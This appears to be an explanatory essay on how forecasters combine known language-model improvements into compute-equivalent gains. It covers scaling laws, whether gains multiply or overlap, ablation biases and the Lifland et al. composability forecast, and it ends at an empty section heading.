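# Forecasting language models by combining known improvements: do the gains multiply or overlap?

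## How a forecast is built from known improvements

A large language model is a program that continues text, one fragment at a time, using statistical patterns from a very large body of writing. These models have improved quickly because developers use more computing power on each one and keep finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. Growth in computing power is fairly easy to measure. But as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, nobody has a clear account of which methods brought which gains.

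One way to forecast what better methods will add is to start from those that researchers already know. A forecaster who does so takes four steps:

1. List the techniques that help.
2. Give each technique a size, in a unit that makes different techniques comparable.
3. Combine the sizes into one total.
4. Date the total: estimate when a model that uses the combination will appear.

Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, took all four steps in March 2024 for techniques that improve a finished model. They listed nineteen entries, dated from May 2020 to October 2023, and gave each a rough size. They then used a rule to combine the sizes into a running total and dated that total by when the techniques were released. They say that much of this is guesswork and that experiments should replace it. Release dates are also a poor guide to when the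 leading models adopted a technique.

### Where the techniques act

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. Every token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and vocabularies have grown. Skarupke, in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, a January 2026 review of two years of small improvements, gives 32,000 entries for Meta's Llama 2, 128,000 for Llama 3 and 201,000 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. A larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens, so the model needs fewer steps to process it. But it also requires larger tables for translating between tokens and the model's internal numbers. In GPT-OSS, those tables hold more than a fifth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) used for any one token.

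Pre-training is the long first stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The loss is the average error of these predictions, where each error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. A lower loss means better predictions.

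*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for an open model with 32 billion parameters. The team removed duplicate documents, repeated the better ones more often, and drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion. "Better training data" refers to this sort of filtering and mixing. Pre-training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips.

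Post-training took about nine more days. It turns a program that continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the three methods the Olmo team used. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on prompts paired with good responses. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a fixed program can check, such as mathematics exercises, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

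A trained model outputs probabilities for the next token, and decoding is the procedure that turns them into an answer. Software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Changes to decoding can improve a model's answers without retraining it. With majority voting, for instance, the software generates many answers to one question and keeps the most common. Speculative decoding, which Skarupke also mentions, produces several tokens at once, which makes answers cheaper but not better, so it doesn't belong on a list meant to forecast capability.

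### The scaling law

Scaling means training a larger model on more text, and its effect is regular enough to write down. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. A/N^α is the extra error from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on only D tokens. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to results. The exponents α and β set how fast each error shrinks as N and D grow.

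Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. A good approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Olmo 3's initial pre-training, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, therefore used about 10^24 FLOP.

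The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were inaccurate. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed exponents added further error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The old constants imply that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla, the model they built to test their findings, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, of which 0.16 is error that a larger run could remove.

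A developer with a fixed budget will split it between N and D so as to make the loss as low as possible. At the best split, moving a little of the budget from parameters to tokens changes nothing, which requires that αA/N^α = βB/D^β. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) works through the algebra. What comes out is a single curve of loss against compute:

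L(C) = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

Here K is another constant. With the corrected values, γ is about 0.18, so doubling the compute removes about 12 percent of the removable error. At Chinchilla's scale, this lowers the loss from 1.974 to about 1.956. Halving the removable error would take nearly fifty times the compute. Small differences in loss therefore correspond to large differences in compute, which is one reason forecasters prefer to measure gains in compute.

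Several kinds of improvement fit the formula badly. The loss is an average per token, so a new tokenizer changes the unit of measurement along with the model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which gave an earlier version of the law, notes that its scale constants depend on tokenization. D stands for fresh text, but the value of repeated text decays rapidly, according to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026). The formula also leaves out post-training, which has been taking a growing share of the effort. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that companies were working to raise spending on the reinforcement-learning stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions (*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*).

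### Giving a technique a size

Suppose a standard method reaches a certain loss with 10^23 FLOP, and a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) reaches the same loss with half as much. The new optimizer has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. A developer who adopts it and still uses 10^23 FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and can expect the loss that the standard method would have reached with that much compute. In the formula, adopting a technique with gain G replaces C with G × C.

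Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned this into a procedure that also works for test scores. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, both without and with the technique. They then estimate the compute C′ that would reach the better score without the technique, and divide C′ by C to get the gain. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number, because some gains change with the size of the training run.

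Amodei explains the same idea in terms of money. With a "compute multiplier" of 2, a model that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. He says every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, usually of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10.

Outsiders rarely have the two matched training runs the definition requires, so they often estimate only a bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues concluded that the gain from tools exceeds a factor of 20 on those tests.

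The size of the gain depends heavily on the tests used. For InstructGPT, an early use of human feedback in post-training, the same method gives a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tasks. Lifland and colleagues wanted a single figure for an average task and had to improvise. They estimated a gain of 20 from web browsing on question answering, counted question answering as two-fifths of what mattered, and used 8. For chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, they used 3; the original paper had implied a gain of more than 9 on many tests, and a later one about 1.5 on several.

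Measuring the gain from better data requires holding everything else constant. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares an old and a new data recipe on a model with 10 billion parameters, using 300 billion tokens of each. The new recipe did better on every group of tests, especially code and mathematics, and because model size and compute were equal, the improvement can be attributed to the data. But the comparison gives only a difference in scores. Converting that into a compute-equivalent gain would require finding out how much longer a model would have to train on the old recipe to match the new one.

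Where nobody has run such experiments, forecasters borrow figures from the literature. Gundlach and colleagues found published figures of 1.68 for better tokenizers, at most 3 for better data, and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model works on each token. They trusted only the mixture-of-experts figure enough to include it in their totals. Other improvements have no figure. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts methods for handling longer texts in a separate category and describes them as probably very important, but offers no way to quantify them. A compute-equivalent gain may not exist for these methods, because no amount of training compute would let a model limited to a few pages take in a whole book.

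### Extending a trend instead

A forecaster can also work without a list of known improvements. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's loss on standard texts, size (N), amount of training data (D) and publication date. In its scaling law, N and D are each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication, and the growth rates are estimated from the data. The fitted law shows that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. A forecaster can extend that rate into the future without identifying what caused the decline.

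A historical trend reflects methods that no outsider could have listed, including ones that laboratories kept secret. Extending it assumes that new discoveries will keep arriving at the same pace. A list of improvements contains only what people know today, so a forecast built from it is likely to be too low over a horizon of several years.

Epoch AI, the research institute where most of the study's authors worked, also concedes that the fitted model cannot reliably estimate the impact of specific innovations. The trend therefore can't be used to predict what three particular techniques would do for a particular laboratory, or what would happen if one source of gains dried up. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, added that the method treats all laboratories at a given date as having equally good software, which is clearly false, and that no existing estimate of this kind fully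 captures improvements in post-training. A forecast built from a list of individual improvements can include those made in post-training.

### Why the combining step matters

A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5, used alone, cuts the compute needed for a given result by a third. If ten such techniques each still cut compute by a third when the other nine are in place, the gains multiply, and the total is 1.5^10, or about 58. If all ten are different ways of removing duplicate documents from the training data, using one leaves nothing for the other nine to remove, and the total is 1.5. If the ten fall into three groups, where the techniques in each group do the same job and the three jobs are independent, the total is 1.5^3, or about 3.4.

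All three cases use the same list of improvements and the same sizes. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. At that pace, a factor of 58 equals nearly three years of growth in compute, and a factor of 1.5 equals about three and a half months.

Multiplication also magnifies errors in the estimated gains. If each of the ten techniques is really worth a factor of 1.4, the product drops from 58 to 29, and if each is worth 1.6, it rises to 110. Few published estimates are nearly that precise. Davidson and colleagues left how much the techniques on their list would deliver together as an open question for experiments.

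## What it means for gains to multiply, overlap or reinforce each other

Ten techniques that each have a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 can have a combined gain of 58, 3.4 or only 1.5, depending on how much they overlap. These cases are easiest to define exactly for two techniques, X and Y. Let f(X) be the compute-equivalent gain of X alone, f(Y) the gain of Y alone, and f(XY) the gain of a model that uses both.

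- The gains multiply when f(XY) equals f(X) × f(Y).
- The gains overlap when f(XY) is smaller than that product.
- The gains reinforce each other when f(XY) is larger than that product.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that forecasters conventionally assume that gains multiply. Under that assumption, a twofold gain and a threefold gain should combine into a sixfold gain. The combined gain might be only fourfold if the two overlap, or ninefold if they reinforce each other.

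All these gains have to refer to the same loss, as Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, specify. Let C₀ be the compute the standard method needs to reach that loss, C_X the compute needed with X, and C_XY the compute needed with both. Then

C₀/C_XY = (C₀/C_X) × (C_X/C_XY)

The left side is f(XY), and C₀/C_X is f(X). The last factor is the gain from adding Y to a model that already has X. So the gains multiply only if Y gives the same gain with X as without it.

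The composability exponent puts a number on the answer. Suppose X has the larger gain. The exponent c is the number for which

f(XY) = f(X) × f(Y)^c

Lifland and colleagues used such exponents in their forecast. If X alone gives a gain of 3 and Y alone gives a gain of 2, their combined gain is 3 × 2^c. That is 6 when c is 1 and about 4.2 when c is 0.5. When c is 0, the combined gain is 3, so Y adds nothing. The exponent can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the combined gain is 9, c is about 1.6. If it is only 2.5, c is negative, and a developer who already has X should leave Y out.

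Exponents for small gains are hard to measure. If Y alone gives a gain of 1.1x, an error of 5 percent in f(XY) changes c by about 0.5.

### Incompatible methods and tests with no room left

Some pairs of improvements have no f(XY) because the two can't be used together. For example, each layer of a neural network applies an activation function, a simple formula that transforms the layer's internal numbers. A developer who replaces the formula GeLU with the newer SwiGLU no longer uses GeLU in that layer, so a forecaster should count only the better of the two.

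Some methods are also too expensive to combine. Davidson and colleagues describe a method that generates 100 candidate solutions and has a second model pick the best. They also describe LATS, a program that makes a model explore and revise many approaches, which costs about 80 times as much as a plain answer. Using LATS to produce each of the 100 candidates would cost about 8,000 times as much as one plain answer, before any grading. A forecast would therefore count only the better method, as it would if the two overlapped completely. But cheaper computing could make this combination affordable, whereas it wouldn't make two methods that do the same job more useful together.

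A test's maximum score can also limit the gain that can be measured. Suppose X alone raises a score from 80 to 98 percent, and Y alone raises it to 97. Together they can score at most two points higher than X alone, however much they would gain on a harder test. Converting scores into compute doesn't always help. If the standard method levels off below the pair's score, it can't match that score with any amount of compute, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain is then undefined.

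### Why the scaling law predicts multiplication

Suppose one technique makes each parameter worth a ordinary parameters, and another makes each training token worth b ordinary tokens. With both in use, the scaling law becomes

L = E + A/(aN)^α + B/(bD)^β

If N′ = aN and D′ = bD, the formula becomes the ordinary scaling law for a model with N′ parameters trained on D′ tokens. The real training run uses C = 6ND of compute, while an ordinary run with N′ parameters and D′ tokens would use 6N′D′ = 6(aN)(bD) = abC.

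A developer who can choose any N and D that require compute C can therefore reach any N′ and D′ that would ordinarily require abC. The lowest loss they can achieve is exactly what the standard method would achieve with abC. Effective compute is abC, so the separate gains, a and b, multiply.

This only works if the developer chooses new values of N and D. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, if a technique doubles the worth of each parameter, the best model is about 29 percent smaller and trained on about 40 percent more text, so the best number of tokens per parameter nearly doubles. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters shifted when it multiplied every parameter count by a constant and refitted the law. The constant A absorbed nearly all of the change, and the exponents hardly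 moved.

Ho and colleagues assumed this multiplication in their historical estimate. They added the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data to get the growth rate of effective compute. If each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. Their result therefore isn't evidence that gains multiply.

The derivation also assumes a scaling law in which model size and data contribute separate errors. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that this formula predicts the original Chinchilla results less well than more flexible statistical methods. Fitting each model size separately gives data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the formula uses a single value of about 0.37. If the exponent does change with model size, a technique that makes parameters more effective also changes how much extra data helps, and abC is only an approximation.

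The algebra also doesn't determine how gains combine when two techniques both improve parameters. The gains might multiply, making each parameter worth a₁ × a₂ ordinary ones. Or both techniques might fix the same weakness, in which case the second would add little.

### What happens when data runs short

The developer can't choose D freely if there is no more good text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that high-quality text is often so scarce that developers train on it several times. The paper describes a model of repetition in which further passes can't raise the effective amount of data above a ceiling.

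With the corrected constants, about 0.081 of Chinchilla's removable error comes from its limited size and 0.075 from its limited data. If its developers had no more text, even an infinitely good use of parameters would remove only the 0.081. The standard method could match that result with about 60 times Chinchilla's compute if it could use more text. So when text is fixed, the gain from using parameters better can't exceed about 60, however large the value a that the scaling law would otherwise give it.

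Conversely, a fixed model size limits the gain from better data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives E + A/N^α as the loss that remains when a model of fixed size has unlimited fresh data. For a model of Chinchilla's size, this caps the gain at about 40.

A cap changes how gains combine long before it is reached. The table below uses the same constants and keeps Chinchilla's size and number of tokens fixed. Each technique makes either parameters or tokens ten times as valuable, and the gains are relative to a standard method with no restrictions on model size or number of tokens.

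| Techniques | Separate gains | Product | Gain of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that improve parameters | 6.6 and 6.6 | 44 | 20 |
| One that improves parameters, one that improves tokens | 6.6 and 6.0 | 40 | 100 |

The two parameter techniques overlap because the error from limited data remains and becomes a growing share of the total error. The parameter technique and the token technique reinforce each other because each removes the error that limits the gain from the other. If N and D could be chosen freely, each pair would be worth 100, provided the two parameter techniques don't fix the same weakness.

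The result also depends on the reference algorithm. If the standard method is also limited to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, matching a model whose parameters are ten times as effective takes exactly ten times the parameters and ten times the compute, so the gain is 10 again and two such gains multiply. But the standard method can then no longer get below a loss of 1.89, so a data technique that lets a model get below that loss has no finite gain.

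### The verdict depends on the yardstick

Researchers who test medical treatments in pairs have the same problem. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives two definitions of an interaction, one based on differences between response rates and one on their ratios. Suppose 10 percent of patients recover untreated, 20 percent with drug A, 30 percent with drug B and 40 percent with both. The drugs add 10 and 20 points separately and 30 together, so the differences show no interaction. But the drugs overlap when measured by ratios, because A doubles the recovery rate and B triples it, while both together raise it fourfold rather than sixfold.

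For language models, the choice is between compute, loss and test scores. Gundlach and colleagues turn the originally published scaling law around to give the compute needed for a loss L:

compute = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

At 10^22 FLOP, this formula gives a loss of about 2.14. A technique with a gain of 2 lowers the loss by about 0.045, and one with a gain of 3 lowers it by 0.070. If the gains multiply fully, together they have a gain of 6 and lower the loss by 0.108, which is less than the 0.115 from adding the two reductions. Comparing losses this way would therefore suggest a slight overlap that doesn't exist in compute. The pattern is the same with the corrected constants, which give reductions of 0.038 and 0.058 separately and 0.089 together, compared with a sum of 0.095.

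The shortfall arises because each gain removes a fixed share of the remaining removable error. For the same reason, a constant gain lowers the loss by less as training runs grow. In the formula above, a gain of 2 lowers the loss by 0.045 at 10^22 FLOP but by only 0.022 at 10^24. A shrinking reduction in loss therefore doesn't show that a technique is becoming less useful.

Test scores can be much more misleading. Lifland and colleagues model a score as an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute quadruples the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). Suppose also that two techniques each have a gain of 10 and that their gains multiply fully.

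| Score with neither | Score with one | Score with both | Sum of the separate rises | Rise with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 24.6% | 11 points | 23 points |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 60 points | 60 points |
| 90% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 15 points | 9 points |

The techniques are the same in every row. On a hard test they seem to reinforce each other strongly, on a medium test their effects add up, and on an easy test they seem to overlap.

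Compute-equivalent gains are meant to correct for this, but they do so only if the forecaster knows how scores rise with compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains for Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text. Adding majority voting raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 1,700 to 1,200,000 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high, and suspect they were wrong to assume that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

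Some interactions remain even when the results are measured on a different scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a paper on psychological measurement, explains that changing the scale without changing the order of the results can remove an interaction, but can't turn a better result into a worse one. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of a gene variant that increases a trait in one environment and reduces it in another. For language models, the equivalent is a technique that lowers the loss on its own but raises it when another technique is present. These two techniques conflict whether the results are measured in loss or in compute.

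Unless two improvements conflict outright, a forecaster has to pick one scale for measuring gains and use it throughout. Compute is the practical choice because the forecast multiplies a gain by an amount of compute.

### Adding one technique or removing one

Testing a pair of techniques takes four training runs: with neither, with only X, with only Y, and with both. Five techniques have 32 combinations and ten have 1,024, so researchers usually add one technique at a time to an old baseline or remove one at a time from a modern system. Removing a component or restoring its older version is called an ablation.

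The two shortcuts agree only if the gains multiply. In this table, X alone gives a 2× gain and Y alone gives a 3× gain, while the gain from the pair varies. Removing X from the pair leaves Y, so the measured gain from X is f(XY)/f(Y).

| Case | Gain of the pair | Adding: X, Y | Product | Removing: X, Y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 6 | 2, 3 | 6 | 2, 3 | 6 |
| Overlap | 4 | 2, 3 | 6 | 1.3, 2 | 2.7 |
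| Reinforce | 9 | 2, 3 | 6 | 3, 4.5 | 13.5 |

When gains overlap, multiplying the gains measured by adding each technique alone overstates the total gain, and multiplying the gains measured by removing each technique from the full combination understates it. When gains reinforce each other, the first product is too low and the second is too high. For two techniques, the total gain is always the square root of the two products multiplied together. If the products are 6 and 13.5, for example, the total gain is the square root of 81, or 9.

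Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, describe an extreme case for investment strategies, in which two features do exactly the same job and either one or both together raise performance from 0 to 1. Adding each feature alone gives them a total credit of 2, while removing each alone from the pair gives them a total of 0. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system for choosing AI models, reports a milder, real example. A model's name and its description each helped the system considerably when used alone, but because they carry much of the same information, removing only one understated how much they mattered.

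Researchers can also add techniques one after another, but then the credit depends on the order. Davidson and colleagues reproduce such a sequence for AlphaCode, a system that solves programming problems. Six additions raised its success rate from 6.7 to 12.2 percent. The rate fell from 7.7 to 6.8 percent with the third addition, which labelled the training problems by topic and difficulty. This sequence doesn't show whether the labels would have helped if they had come first or last. Moehle and colleagues recommend averaging a feature's contribution over all possible orders, a method known as the Shapley value. This divides the credit fairly but requires results for many combinations.

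In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five changes to a small model. One change was a gate, a learned filter on the output of the model's attention layers, which carry information between tokens. The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the plain model, but made almost no difference on average across the tested combinations. A forecaster who relied on the first figure would have counted a gain that mostly disappears in a model with other improvements.

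Whether a test adds or removes components also matters for interpreting the best-known measured shortfall. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and put older components back, first one at a time and then all together. The product of the separate effects was larger than the combined effect, and they call the gains "sub-multiplicative". When newer components are removed, as they were here, overlap makes the product too small. A product that is too large means that at least some of the newer components reinforce each other, even though the term "sub-multiplicative" suggests overlap.

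Their own analogy fits this reading. A Ford Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. A test that swapped only the engine would then overstate how much engine improvements alone have contributed to car performance since 1908.

Interactions are also easier to get wrong than single gains. Measuring an interaction requires comparing four runs instead of two, so random variation between runs produces about 1.4 times as much error. Hidden differences in set-up can cause even larger errors. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment that seemed to show a strong interaction between a model's architecture and its training data. The two versions of the model, one with a component removed, had used the same random seed, but 53 of the 140 blocks of parameters they shared had started with different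 values. Once the researchers copied the starting values across, the estimated interaction went from −0.69 to +0.07, which was indistinguishable from zero. The component still improved the model, but it didn't change how much the training data helped.

The most useful figure for forecasting the next model is how much a technique improves a system that already uses the leading methods, rather than how much it improves an old baseline.

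### What makes gains overlap or reinforce each other

Techniques that correct the same error overlap. How much they overlap depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 30 percent of the training text is duplicates and 20 percent is spam, and neither teaches the model anything. For a model of a given size, removing the duplicates reduces compute by 30 percent, a 1.43-fold gain. Removing the spam reduces it by 20 percent, a 1.25-fold gain.

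If all the spam is also duplicated, the spam filter adds nothing, and the two filters together give a gain of 1.43. If spam is equally common among duplicates and other text, 56 percent of the text remains and the gains multiply to 1.79. If none of the spam is duplicated, only half the text remains and the combined gain is 2. The filters then reinforce each other, although neither affects how the other works. The spam filter saves the same amount of compute as it would alone, but that is a larger share of the compute left after duplicates are removed.

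Techniques that make better use of the same resource overlap when another resource runs short. Using parameters better helps less and less if the developer has run out of text, as the Chinchilla example showed. Techniques can also compete for a resource. Sengupta's gate needed extra parameters, so Sengupta made other layers narrower to keep the total about the same. The experiment therefore tested whether the gate was a better use of those parameters than wider layers, and adding the gate without narrowing the other layers might have done better.

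Reinforcement is strongest when one method makes another possible. Generating 100 solutions to a problem is of little use without a way to choose among them, and a selection method is useless with only one solution, so each would look worthless if tested alone. AlphaCode does both. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, with its selection methods in place, generating a million candidates instead of a thousand gives a gain of more than 100.

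Training methods can depend on each other too. The value of the optimizer Adam, for example, depends partly on the architecture it trains. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Adam makes Transformers more efficient to train, but most of the best LSTMs, older networks that read text one token at a time, used other optimizers.

Poor tuning can make gains look as if they overlap. A new technique often changes the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) or the best split between parameters and data. If researchers tune the settings for X and for Y but not for the two together, the combination will do worse than it could. Chen and colleagues therefore worked out separate settings for every architecture they compared. Sengupta tuned the learning rate for each optimizer but not for each architecture, and acknowledges that separately tuned versions might do better.

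Knowing how two methods work is not always enough to predict how they combine. ReAct has a model alternate between reasoning and actions such as searches. LATS came a year later, and Lifland and colleagues thought it had more or less replaced ReAct. But on HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts, they estimated gains of about 4 times for ReAct, 400 times for LATS, and 1,800 times for the two together. The combined gain is slightly more than the product of the separate gains, though the figure for LATS comes from a curve fitted to only two data points.

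## A forecast that discounts each further gain

Developers have many ways to improve a finished model. They can teach it to use a browser, give it a better prompt or train it a little more on selected examples. Researchers usually test each method on different tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues converted published results into compute-equivalent gains and sorted the methods into five categories:

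- **Tools:** the model learns to use outside software, such as a search engine.
- **Prompting:** the user changes the text that the model receives. Few-shot prompting, for example, puts a few solved examples before the question.
- **Scaffolding:** a program calls the model many times, hands it subtasks and stores the intermediate results.
- **Solution choice:** the model writes several answers, and some procedure selects one.
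- **Data:** the developer trains the model further on better or additional examples.

They relied on published comparisons, such as the one between Toolformer and GPT-3, and ran no experiments of their own. In another comparison, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a verifier (a copy trained to judge solutions) picked the best. With the verifier, the smaller model beat a 175-billion-parameter version that answered directly and had used about 26 times as much training compute. Verification therefore improved results by as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute would have.

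Davidson and colleagues typically found gains of 5 to 30 on tests that suited the technique. The extra training usually used less than 1 percent as much computation as the original training, although some techniques needed at least 100 times as much computation for each answer. One method, which looks up passages similar to the text the model is predicting, gave a gain of 43 on one collection of texts and almost no gain on two others.

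The largest gains in the survey came from combinations of techniques. WebGPT, which pairs a browser with a choice among several answers, had a gain of more than 220 on a test of truthfulness. Even so, Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining techniques aimed at the same task yields much less than the product of their separate gains, since that product would soon become extremely high.

### How the forecast works

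Lifland and colleagues needed to estimate the total gain for risk assessment, because if a company publishes a model or someone steals it, its abilities keep growing as people add new techniques. They asked how much the best combination of techniques within a cost limit would add to a fixed model by each date. They set the limit at 10 percent of the original training cost and 100 times the original cost per answer. Two of the techniques they list exceed the per-answer limit. Verification multiplies the cost of an answer by about 200, and the scaffold LATS multiplies it by about 160.

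The gains in this forecast describe models from the time of GPT-3 and GPT-4 and are now mostly of historical interest. But the method of combining them could work for any list of improvements.

They began by computing a total for each category. They took the techniques in order of release, raised each new gain to a composability exponent, and multiplied the running total by the result. In the prompting category, few-shot prompting came first, with a gain of 26. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain of 3, and they gave it an exponent of 0.5 because they thought the two combined only partly. The total was 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45, instead of the 78 that full multiplication would give.

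The other exponents are also educated guesses. Looking up similar text does nearly the same job as using a browser, so its gain of 2 got an exponent of only 0.2. Majority voting got 0.9 because it seemed largely independent of other ways to choose an answer. When a new technique's gain was larger than the running total, as with LATS, the forecast applied the exponent to that total instead of to the new gain.

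They then sorted the category totals from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and combined them with this formula:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The same composability constant, M, applies to all the categories. With M set to 0.6, the powers are 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13.

| Category | Last step of the calculation | Category total | Contribution when M = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
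| Data | 134 × 10^0.1 | 169 | 169 |
| Solution choice | 20 × 5 × 1.5^0.9 × 3^0.1 | 161 | 21 |
| Prompting | 26 × 3^0.5 | 45 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding | 20 × 7^0.4 | 44 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 9 × 7^0.3 | 16 | 1.4 |

If the contributions multiply, then by October 2023 the techniques together would have improved a model as much as training it with about 45,500 times the compute.

With this formula, the total is never lower than the best category alone, and further categories add less and less. The formula also limits the sum of the powers, which can never exceed 2.5 when M is 0.6, however many categories there are. If every category had a gain of 100, the total would stay below 100^2.5, or 100,000. Multiplying the gains in full would exceed that with three categories.

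One weakness is that the discount depends on a category's rank rather than on evidence of overlap. Tools get the steepest discount because they have the smallest total gain. Doubling that gain raises the forecast by only 9 percent, while doubling the gain from data doubles the forecast. Yet a browser can supply facts that a model couldn't produce no matter how many answers it wrote, so tools may overlap with the other categories less than the formula assumes.

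The data category's running total also jumps from 30 to 134 at an entry with an exponent of 0, which should leave the total unchanged, and no other entry explains the increase. Without the jump, the data total would be about 38 and the combined gain about 19,000.

### The discount decides the forecast

Lifland and colleagues fitted a trend line to the total over time for each of four values of M that they considered defensible. The table lists the slopes, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, beside the October 2023 totals that the formula gives for each value. It also includes the two extremes, M = 0, which counts only the best category, and M = 1, which multiplies all five in full.

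| M | Combined gain, October 2023 | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 169 | | |
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 4-fold |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 0.8 | 6-fold |
| 0.6 | 45,500 | 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 | 40-fold |
| 1 | 860 million | | |

At M = 0.3, these techniques improve a model roughly fourfold a year, about as quickly as growth in training compute does. At M = 0.8, they improve it roughly 40-fold a year. Over three years, the same techniques with the same individual gains produce a 63-fold improvement under the first assumption and a 63,000-fold improvement under the second.

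The combined gain depends much less on the sizes of the five category totals than on M. Halving all five totals would make the combined gain at M = 0.6 about five times smaller. Keeping the original totals and raising M from 0.6 to 0.8 makes the gain 53 times larger.

Lifland and colleagues estimated M without running an experiment. They tried a few combinations, took the median of what seemed roughly right and weighed some arguments. One reason for a low value was that some techniques are too expensive to use together. Another was that researchers tend to publish a technique with results from the tasks it suits best, and two techniques may not suit the same task.

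The main argument for a high value was the surprising result for LATS and ReAct on HotpotQA. Lifland and colleagues assumed that ten times the compute raises the score on this test by 15 points. ReAct alone raised it by 9 points, LATS alone by 39, and the two together by 49. Under that assumption, adding points is equivalent to multiplying compute, so if the gains multiplied fully, the two together would add 48 points, equivalent to about 1,600 times the compute. The observed 49 points are equivalent to about 1,848 times.

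The composability exponent is therefore about 1.1. The 0.1 above 1 comes from a single point on the test, so it is weak evidence that LATS and ReAct reinforce each other. The result is much stronger evidence against complete overlap, because the pair would have scored ten points lower if LATS had replaced ReAct. In the table of techniques, Lifland and colleagues compromised on an exponent of 0.4 for LATS.

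### Their objections to the measure

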